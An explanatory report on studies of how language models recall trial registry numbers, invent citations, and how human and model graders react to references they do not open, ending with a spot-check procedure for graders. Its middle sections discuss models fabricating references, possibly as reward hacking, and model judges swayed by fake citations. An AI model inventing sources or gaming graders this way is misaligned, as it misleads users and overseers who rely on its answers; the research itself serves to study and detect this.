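Registered clinical trials also have arbitrary codes. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, gives each trial a code made up of the letters NCT and eight digits. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) tested whether models that predict trial outcomes are actually remembering them. Fezzi gave four models the designs of 675 large, late-stage cancer trials, without the title, registry number or patient count, then asked whether they recognised each trial and, if so, what its registry number and outcome were.

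| Model | Claims to recognise the trial | Gives the exact number | Recalled outcome is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 63% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 43% | 82% |

The models can't have worked out these numbers from the designs. Registries issue numbers roughly in order, so a trial's start date could narrow down the first few digits, but not the last ones. Claude did almost as well on trials whose results were posted in 2025 or later, giving the exact number for 66% of them. An arbitrary code can therefore be easy for a model to recall.

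The age of the models probably explains part of the contrast with phenotype codes, since Claude Opus 5.5 is about two years newer than GPT-4o. In Pericharla and colleagues' tests, accuracy on Gene Ontology codes rose from 1.0% for the smallest model to 13.5% for a larger one and 33.3% for GPT-4o, so current models may do considerably better on all these vocabularies. But using a newer model does not ensure accuracy, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 still invented many SNOMED codes in 2026.

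Exposure probably matters more. Medical journals generally require authors to print a trial's registry number, often in the abstract, and other websites copy the abstract. Fezzi also included only trials with posted results. The registry number of a late-stage cancer trial like these may appear in several papers, conference abstracts and press releases, while the average phenotype code appears about once in PubMed Central.

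Fezzi's prompts also gave the models much more information. Pericharla and colleagues' prompts contained a term of a few words, while Fezzi's contained the drugs, the disease, the type of sponsor and what the trial measured, along with up to 6,000 characters of eligibility rules. Those rules come from the same registry record as the trial's number, and probably no other trial has exactly the same ones. The single word "tremor" is a much weaker cue to its code. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that models reproduced much more memorised text when given longer prompts.

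These explanations lead to different predictions. If the long prompt matters most, Claude should do much worse when it receives only a one-line description of each trial. If exposure matters most, it should still recall the numbers of famous trials but fail on obscure ones, even with the full design. Asking the same model for phenotype codes would show how much of the result comes from the model being newer. Fezzi's audit did not include these comparisons.

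It also provides only limited evidence about recall of content. About 75% of the trials ran to completion, so a model that always answered "completed" would be right about as often as DeepSeek was. The models did distinguish completed trials from stopped ones better than chance, but they may have inferred some outcomes from information about the drugs. Claude also recalled failure too readily, since 30% of the trials it recalled as stopped had finished.

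The audit also doesn't show whether a trial number is enough to retrieve the trial. When Fezzi gave the models only a number and title, they predicted outcomes about as well as they did from the full design. But the title usually names the drug and the disease, so the models may have ignored the number. Asking for a trial's design from its number alone would show whether models can produce these codes more easily than they can say what they refer to, as with phenotype codes.

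## How graders respond to references they do not open

Readers often judge an answer without opening the sources it cites, and so do many models that act as judges. Developers use these judgements to compare and train models. If graders reward references for looking right, training might teach models to produce more references that look right, whether or not the sources exist or support the answer.

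For graders to cause models to invent references, they must prefer answers with references, fail to check them, and influence training enough to change what models write. The evidence is strongest for the preference, but it comes mainly from older language models used as judges, some of which changed their verdicts when researchers added a fake citation. Models are also poor at checking references, but there is little direct evidence of how often people check them. Models invent more references after the training that turns them into chatbots, though researchers have not shown that graders' rewards are the cause.

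### What experts and model judges preferred

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections in which experts chose the better of two answers to a scientific question. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA 169 by 31 PhD-level annotators. Every answer had at least one citation. The experts could open the cited sources, but the data don't show whether they did. Four open models then judged the same pairs from the text alone.

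For each answer, Hou and colleagues counted the citations and measured their variety with this formula:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer scores 2 if it cites four papers once each, 0.81 if it cites one paper three times and another once, and 0 if it cites a single paper four times.

Longer or fuller answers may also have more citations, so the researchers used a regression to hold length and content constant. To measure content, they removed the citations and used BERTScore to estimate how much of each answer had no counterpart in the other. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer in variety or number grows by one standard deviation:

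| Grader | Variety, SciArena | Number, SciArena | Variety, ResearchQA | Number, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | No clear effect |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No clear effect | +8.8 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

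Experts preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. The effect of variety in SciArena is small, raising a 50% chance of winning to 51.8%, and its confidence interval almost includes zero. These results suggest that experts dislike repeated citations of the same papers. They don't show that a longer reference list always loses, because citing a new source usually increases both the variety and the number of citations.

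The control for content measures only how much two answers differ, not which one is correct. An answer that draws on more papers may be better, and experts may choose it for that reason rather than for its references. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Because every answer had citations, the study can't show whether graders prefer answers with references to answers without them.

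Experts did penalise one kind of error, which a reader can find without opening any sources. ResearchQA answers have numbered citations and a list of sources at the end, but sometimes a number has no entry in the list, or an entry has no number in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points among experts and had no clear effect on any of the model judges.

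### Adding a fake reference

To test whether references cause a preference, researchers have to change only the references. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent a citation for the worse answer in each of 150 pairs. Six models judged the pairs with and without the fake citation. They also judged unaltered pairs twice, to show how often a verdict changes by chance.

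| Judge | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict after a fake citation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Fake citations had a large effect on ChatGPT's verdicts and almost none on GPT-4 Turbo's. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses. With 150 pairs, the smallest differences may be due to chance. The measure also counts every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the answer with the fake citation. However, Ye and colleagues describe a judge that gave fake citations as a reason for its choice.

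Fake references may sway people as well as language models. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 paper by Guiming Hardy Chen and others, tested both and found this effect in each, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026).

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests on newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and corrected two problems. The better answer always came first in the original data, so a judge that favoured the first answer would look accurate. They put the better answer first in only half the pairs. They also added fake citations to both the better and the worse answers, since a citation may make a judge doubt an answer instead of trusting it.

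Overall, the 2026 language models were less biased than typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return probabilities instead of text. That comparison combines many irrelevant cues, such as emotional tone and claims about what most people prefer, so it doesn't show how much fake citations alone still influence current judges.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) suggests that the appearance of expertise can also influence a grader. Labelling an answer as the work of an expert shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% for labelling it as the work of a human. In both cases the rival answer's author was "unknown". However, the labels described who wrote the answer, not what it cited.

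### Altering real references

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing whether model judges notice bad references, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The judges therefore responded to details in the references, even though they couldn't open the sources.

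But the graders don't seem to check validity carefully. Answers lost 2.7 to 9.2 more points with random past years than with future years, although a publication date in the future is obviously impossible, possibly because the random past years made sources look old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that judges favour answers labelled as recent and seldom mention this in their explanations. In SciArena, however, none of the four judges clearly preferred newer sources.

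In another version, Hou and colleagues swapped the links within a reference list so that they no longer matched the titles. This lowered the judges' preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the four judges. Each title and link still looked normal on its own, so a judge would usually have to open the link to see that it led to a different paper.

### Whether graders would find the errors

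Opening sources doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *GhostCite*, models with search switched on were worse than chance at telling valid references from invented ones. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checking whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But it had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert, and it still failed the work with a score of 0.70. Without the false assessment, the score was 0.99.

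The best-known evidence about human graders concerns style rather than references. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT's own answers on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better.

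On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the models trained on general ChatGPT conversations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain how two machine learning methods differ. Both answers begin with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary, but the content of the imitation model's answer is completely wrong.

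Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. This is plausible, especially since the models in *CLaw* also got higher marks for structure than for legal knowledge. But the crowdworkers rated answers to different questions from those in the factual tests, so the study doesn't show how many errors they missed. The graders also responded to more than style. GPT-4's ratings, which followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', were higher for imitations built on larger models, and these imitations did have more knowledge.

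None of these studies recorded how often people opened a source. A direct test would give graders answers with working links, log which links they open, and include some real sources that contradict the answer.

### Demanding an exact number of references

Some prompts and scoring rules require a set number of references. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, for exactly three DOIs and told it not to hedge. They ran 20 prompts at each of two reasoning settings.

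| Reasoning setting | Exactly three DOIs | No DOIs, with an expression of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| High | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The model therefore usually disobeyed the instruction instead of supplying something in the right format. When the prompt allowed it to give fewer DOIs or admit uncertainty, it gave none about three-quarters of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that the strict prompt produces answers that comply in structure but can't be trusted. The answers that hedged contained no DOIs, so they did not comply. The software looked only for strings in DOI format, and nobody checked whether the DOIs in the other answers led to real papers.

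The scoring rule is a clearer problem than the model's behaviour. Under the strict prompt, a grader would pass an answer with three invented DOIs and fail one that admitted ignorance, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. Training a model on this score would reward it for formatting references correctly, regardless of what they pointed to.

### Invented references before and after post-training

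In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models behave as if training had rewarded them for inventing references. Reward hacking means scoring high on a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to represent. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced.

The study compared models at successive stages of *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining. It used four versions of each of three open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The versions were a base model with no post-training, one trained to imitate example answers, one also trained on preferences between answers, and a final version.

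Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third asked for sources that don't exist. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi registered four main predictions before running the models:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training increases invention most for obscure sources | Not supported |
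| A request for citations increases invention more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported |
| A classifier can detect invented citations from a model's internal state | Supported in a small model, but not tested in the larger one planned |
| A scorer that sees only surface features of citations prefers post-trained answers | Supported, almost entirely because they contain more citations |

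The first prediction was meant to distinguish reward hacking from poor memory. A model that can't remember an obscure paper is in much the same position as a model asked for a paper that doesn't exist, so poor memory should lead to similar behaviour in both cases. Naboulsi expected training that rewarded the appearance of sources to increase invention most where a real source existed but was hard to remember.

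On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. This was not significantly faster than the rise on questions about well-known sources. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated rise became slightly smaller for obscure sources than for well-known ones.

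The second prediction produced the clearest result:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

These figures are again the shares of answers with an invented citation. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because the share was 28 points lower when models were asked for a long answer, with no mention of sources, than when they were asked for citations.

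Base models rarely cite anything, so their low figures are not evidence of greater honesty. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final version. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved more like a post-trained model. Its share of answers with invented citations rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations.

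The number of citations explains part of the increase in post-trained models, because an answer counts if it contains even one invented citation, and answers with more citations are more likely to contain one. Controlling for the number of citations made the effect considerably smaller but did not remove it.

### Whether rewards caused the increase

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models, so a post-trained model asked for sources it can't recall may invent some, even if training never rewarded invented references.

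The timing also weakens the case that rewards cause invented citations. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after training on example answers and 17 times as high after training on preferences. Most of the increase therefore came before graders' preferences entered the training directly. A model that imitates well-referenced answers may learn to write references without learning the content of the sources. Gudibande and colleagues trained models that similarly learned ChatGPT's style without its knowledge.

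Naboulsi built a simple scorer to show that a careless grader could reward this behaviour. It scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, without information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the final version of OLMo 2 to the base version in 86% of comparisons. This preference came mostly from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52%, close to chance, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties.

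Real graders may not do the same. In Hou and colleagues' study, experts preferred answers with fewer citations when variety was equal. So did Skywork-Critic, the only judge in the study trained specifically to score answers. This is compatible with Naboulsi's result, because Hou and colleagues compared answers that all had citations, while Naboulsi's base models usually gave none. Graders could prefer one reference to none and still dislike having many.

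Researchers could settle whether rewards cause models to invent references by training copies of the same model with different rewards. They could reward one copy for every reference, another only for references that exist, and a third only for references that support the answer. If rewards cause invention, the first copy should invent far more references than the others.

### How well the study's own judge worked

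Naboulsi checked 40,840 citations automatically. Software first looked up each one in databases of papers and court cases. A language model with web search then reviewed those the software had not confirmed as real.

In a hand check of 50 citations, the database lookup alone agreed with Naboulsi's labels 46% of the time, and the combined system agreed 96% of the time. But 88% of the citations were real, so a system that called everything real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore checked another 150 citations, with a larger share of them invented. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real.

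In the second check, only 12 of 20 citations that the database lookup had passed as real were correct. The language model had never reviewed citations that passed the lookup. The sample is small, and the true share of correct citations could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, but the problem was serious enough that Naboulsi had the language model review 6,852 of the citations the lookup had passed. This raised the estimate for post-trained models asked for citations from 57.2% to the 73.7% in the table above.

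The language model also made mistakes. When it overruled the lookup and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases, but when it called a citation invented, it was right in only 48 of 60. It also became stricter partway through the work. The share of citations it called invented rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of material hardly changed. This change did not seem to depend on a model's stage of post-training, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between base and post-trained models. The exact percentages are less reliable than that difference, especially because one person did all the hand checks.

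Court cases were especially hard to check, because a single search can confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming its volume and page number. The study may have missed some false legal citations as a result.

Naboulsi had also planned to count real sources cited for claims they don't support, but the language model recorded none. It probably missed them, given how often other studies find such citations. The study's results therefore cover only whether sources exist, and provide no evidence about whether post-training makes models more likely to misrepresent real sources.

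## What a spot check of labels can and cannot show

A reader without time to check every item in a long answer can do a *spot check*, checking a few items and judging the whole answer by them. How much this reveals depends on what the reader checks. A *label check* tests whether a label exists and is well formed, for example whether a cited court case is real. A *content check* compares what the answer attaches to the label with the source.

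### What a passed label check is worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cited items, 800 have correct content, and 99% of those also have a correct label. The other 200 have wrong content, and the value of a label check depends on how many of them still have a correct label.

| | 30% of wrong items have a correct label | 90% of wrong items have a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content, correct label | 792 | 792 |
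| Wrong content, correct label | 60 | 180 |
| Correct content, wrong label | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong content, wrong label | 140 | 20 |
| Chance that the content is correct if the label is | 93% | 81% |
| Chance that the content is wrong if the label is | 95% | 71% |

The 93% comes from Bayes' rule, which here divides the correct items that pass the check by all the items that pass:

P(correct content | correct label) = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

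Before the check, a grader could be 80% confident in an item's content. A correct label raises that to 93% in the first column but only to about 81% in the second.

The models in the two columns get the content wrong equally often, but the second is better at labels. A grader who checked only labels would find errors in 2.8% of the second model's items, compared with 14.8% of the first's, and might conclude that the second was much more reliable. If models improve at labels faster than at content, label checks will become less informative as their results improve.

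In principle, a grader can correct for this. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for estimating accuracy from the verdicts of an imperfect judge, and it works for label checks too:

share of items with correct content = (r − b) / (a − b)

Here r is the share of all items that pass, a is the pass rate among items with correct content, and b is the pass rate among items with wrong content. In the second column, the formula puts the share of items with correct content at (0.972 − 0.90) / (0.99 − 0.90), or 80%. Because the divisor is only 0.09, an error of one percentage point in r changes this result by 11 points, compared with 1.4 points in the first column. The grader also needs content checks to find a and b.

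In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether models can detect money laundering, software checked 1,000 explanations for suitable terms, such as the names of laundering patterns. The explanations passed 84.5% of the time when the verdict was correct and 56.2% of the time when it was incorrect. At those rates, a pass would raise confidence in a verdict from 80% to 86%. Even this may overstate the increase, because 148 of the explanations were empty and could not pass.

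Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found rates closer to the second column. They labelled 256 numerical claims from papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

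Checking only a label's format is even weaker than checking that it exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, models followed the required format, but database searches could not resolve 36–61% of their citations, depending on the model and prompt. When a system takes its labels from a database, as in the SNOMED test with retrieval, nearly all of them exist, so an existence check does little to separate right items from wrong ones.

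### Why checking more labels may not help

Suppose a share q of the items have wrong content, and a check detects such an item with probability d. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of n items is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With q = 0.2, d = 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 86%. The table uses the same q to compare a content check with label checks, taking d for the label checks from the invented example above:

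| Check | 5 items | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check, d = 0.9 | 63% | 86% | 99.7% |
| Label check, 30% of wrong items have a correct label, d = 0.7 | 53% | 78% | 99% |
| Label check, 90% of wrong items have a correct label, d = 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| Label check, all wrong items have a correct label, d = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample helps in the third row only because some of the items with wrong content also have wrong labels. When an item has a correct label but wrong content, d is zero, and a grader could check every label in the document without finding the error.

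Financial auditors have a similar problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American public companies, warns that an auditor can apply an unsuitable procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books will not reveal unrecorded debts.

The formula assumes that the grader draws items at random and that the result of one check doesn't affect the chance of finding an error in the next. In a short document, it slightly understates the chance of finding an error, because a grader doesn't check the same item twice. If exactly four of 20 items are wrong, ten content checks with d = 0.9 find at least one error 93% of the time. The formula can overstate the chance when errors share a cause. A grader who doesn't know that a law has changed may miss every error that results, so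 ten checks may be little more likely to find an error than one.

### What a clean sample proves

Finding no errors in a small sample rules out only high error rates. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the *rule of three*, by which a grader needs roughly 3/q checks without finding an error to be about 95% confident that the error rate is below q. Ten clean checks therefore rule out only error rates above about 30%.

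Official guidance gives similar numbers. In an example in the PCAOB's standard, 60 items without a deviation are adequate evidence that the true deviation rate is no higher than 5%. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service calculates in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) that an inspector needs 300 samples for a 95% chance of detecting a violation that affects 1% of products. Both figures hold only if the check is reliable. If the check misses one error in ten, the grader needs about 11% more checks.

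In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators each checked 1,952 claims from chatbot answers against web pages. This took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per judgement. At that speed, 10 checks take half an hour, 60 take three hours and 300 take 15 hours. Checking a claim against a long report or court decision would probably take longer, since the annotators worked from a prepared list of up to ten pages per claim, which excluded PDFs.

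Showing that a document contains no errors at all is harder than showing that it contains few. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a grader who initially thinks a text is equally likely to be free of errors or to contain exactly two false claims. The grader then checks five claims at random and finds nothing wrong:

| Claims in the text | Chance of missing both errors | Confidence that the text has no errors | Checks needed for 80% confidence |
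|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

Adding true claims to a text with two false ones therefore makes the text more likely to pass and a pass less informative. Length matters much less when the number of errors grows with the text. If a fifth of the claims in an unreliable text are false, confidence after five clean checks falls only from 82% to 76% as the text grows from 10 to 80 claims. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments agree closely with these calculations, but they don't show how well real graders would do, because Bańka and Chudziak assembled the texts from claims already known to be true or false and assumed that every check was correct.

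### The case for checking labels

Software can check the label of every reference, even when there are too many sources for any team of readers to open. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used software to look for 111 million references in academic databases and found matches for 95.1%.

Invented labels can also be a sign of problems elsewhere in a paper. The preprint website arXiv now bans authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, explained that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. 404 Media reports that after the ban, authors must have new papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv.

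Another set of hypothetical rates shows why this reasoning is sound but doesn't work in reverse. Suppose half of authors check their papers carefully and half don't. Careful authors leave an invented reference in 0.1% of papers, and careless ones in 10%. A paper with an invented reference then has a 99% chance of coming from a careless author. But the absence of one raises the chance that the author was careful only from 50% to 53%.

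Dietterich's argument is about authors, so it applies less directly to an answer straight from a chatbot, which the reader already knows nobody has checked. A wrong label is still a good reason to distrust the item it belongs to. In the first example of this section, finding one raised the chance of wrong content from 20% to 95% in one column and 71% in the other.

Label checks are less effective when a grader samples only a few references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers from language-technology conferences, found that most papers with invented references had only a few. If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, a grader who checks ten at random has only a 36% chance of finding at least one of them, while software can check all 50.

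### A procedure for graders

The following steps use software for labels and save human time for content.

1. Check every label automatically. The software should first retrieve the record from a database and then compare it with the reference. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses a language model only for the comparison, with middling scores for real papers whose details are wrong. This avoids asking a model to judge a reference from memory. The main cost is following up false alarms. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) requires a person to check every flagged reference, because databases may lack some conference papers or list a different version of a preprint.

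2. Choose items for content checks at random, before reading the answer. A grader who chooses while reading may favour claims that look odd or are easy to check. Numbering the items and drawing random numbers takes a few minutes. Claims that the answer depends on are an exception, and the grader should check all of them. The PCAOB's standard similarly tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of claims directly answered the user's question, or about three per answer, so this adds roughly nine minutes.

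3. Sample more heavily among rare items, such as little-cited papers and obscure provisions, where models make more errors. This requires sorting the items first and weighting the results afterwards, as explained below.

4. Open the source. A title or search result can confirm the label but usually not the content. This is the most expensive step. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checking claims in an article took about four minutes per verdict, even with AI tools to help them.

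5. Compare one specific claim, such as a number, a condition or the outcome of a case, with the passage that should support it. A source on the right subject may still say something different. Copying the passage into the record takes a little longer but lets someone else review the decision quickly. When two further annotators received the claims and passages for 50 of Niwa and colleagues' items, their verdicts and the original ones all agreed on 94% of them.

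6. Record label errors and content errors separately. A single combined score could rise because the labels improved while the content stayed the same. The extra cost is one more column in a spreadsheet.

Medical researchers distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelled author or wrong page number, from quotation errors, in which a claim misrepresents its source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies and estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical publications were wrong, about half of them seriously. Most of this literature predates chatbots, so a grader should not assume that human writers would have avoided content errors.

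Auditing rules also allow one sample to serve two purposes. Under the PCAOB's standard, the sample should be as large as the more demanding purpose requires, and auditors should evaluate the two kinds of error separately. Similarly, a grader who opens a source to check its content can confirm the label with almost no extra work.

### Weighting the results

Oversampling rare items finds more errors but distorts the overall error rate unless the grader corrects for it. Suppose an answer has 80 references to well-known papers, 5% of them with wrong content, and 20 to obscure papers, 40% of them wrong. The true error rate is 12%. A grader with time for 20 checks could divide them in two ways:

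| Checks | Errors found on average | Raw error rate | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 well-known, 4 obscure | 2.4 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 well-known, 10 obscure | 4.5 | 22.5% | 12% |

The weighted rate is the sum of each group's error rate times its share of all references, so the second row gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%. For this to work, the grader must choose items at random within each group.

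Checking the same number of items from every group can make the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when checks were allocated in proportion to group size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. Proportional sampling is therefore usually better for estimating how common errors are, while sampling rare items heavily is better for finding them.

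A report on a spot check should state how the grader chose the sample. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automated rater's positive verdicts under one type of prompt were right 66.7% of the time on 81 hard cases but in 23 of 24 cases from a representative sample.

### Items that nobody can check

A source may be behind a paywall, out of print or missing from the web. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors testing a company's controls should in most cases count an item they can't check as a failure, and the AUASB's Australian standard has a similar rule. This prevents missing evidence from improving the result.

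It would also be a mistake to treat unconfirmed items as false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built software that traces numbers in a paper to the experiments that produced them. Human annotators agreed with its certification in 78 of 85 cases. The software certified only about a quarter of the claims, but the annotators could trace 57–72% of the uncertified claims that were sampled.

If three of 20 items are wrong and two can't be checked, a grader can report that the error rate in the sample is between 15% and 25%. The PCAOB's standard suggests when that range is enough. An auditor doesn't need to examine the unchecked items if counting them as errors would not change the conclusion.

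### Giving the content checks to a model

Language models could make content checks much cheaper, but a model that often judges answers correctly may still be of little use. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions in Choi and colleagues' test correctly, so a judge could score 80% by approving every answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of those answers correctly, but measuring its mistakes well enough to correct for them would take about four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5's answers directly. Even under favourable assumptions, using a model as judge reduced the need for human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and tested model.

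Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence their human annotators saw. The model recognised more of the traceable numbers than their software did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

A more promising approach is for the model to collect evidence and a person to decide. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers with and without a tool that checks a paper's claims. They found an average of 5.6 problems per paper in 95.6 minutes without help, and 9.4 in 24.8 minutes with the tool's report. The second time excludes the work of producing the report, which the researchers did in advance. The students still had to check the tool's findings, and they rejected about 15% of those that human reviewers had not already reported.
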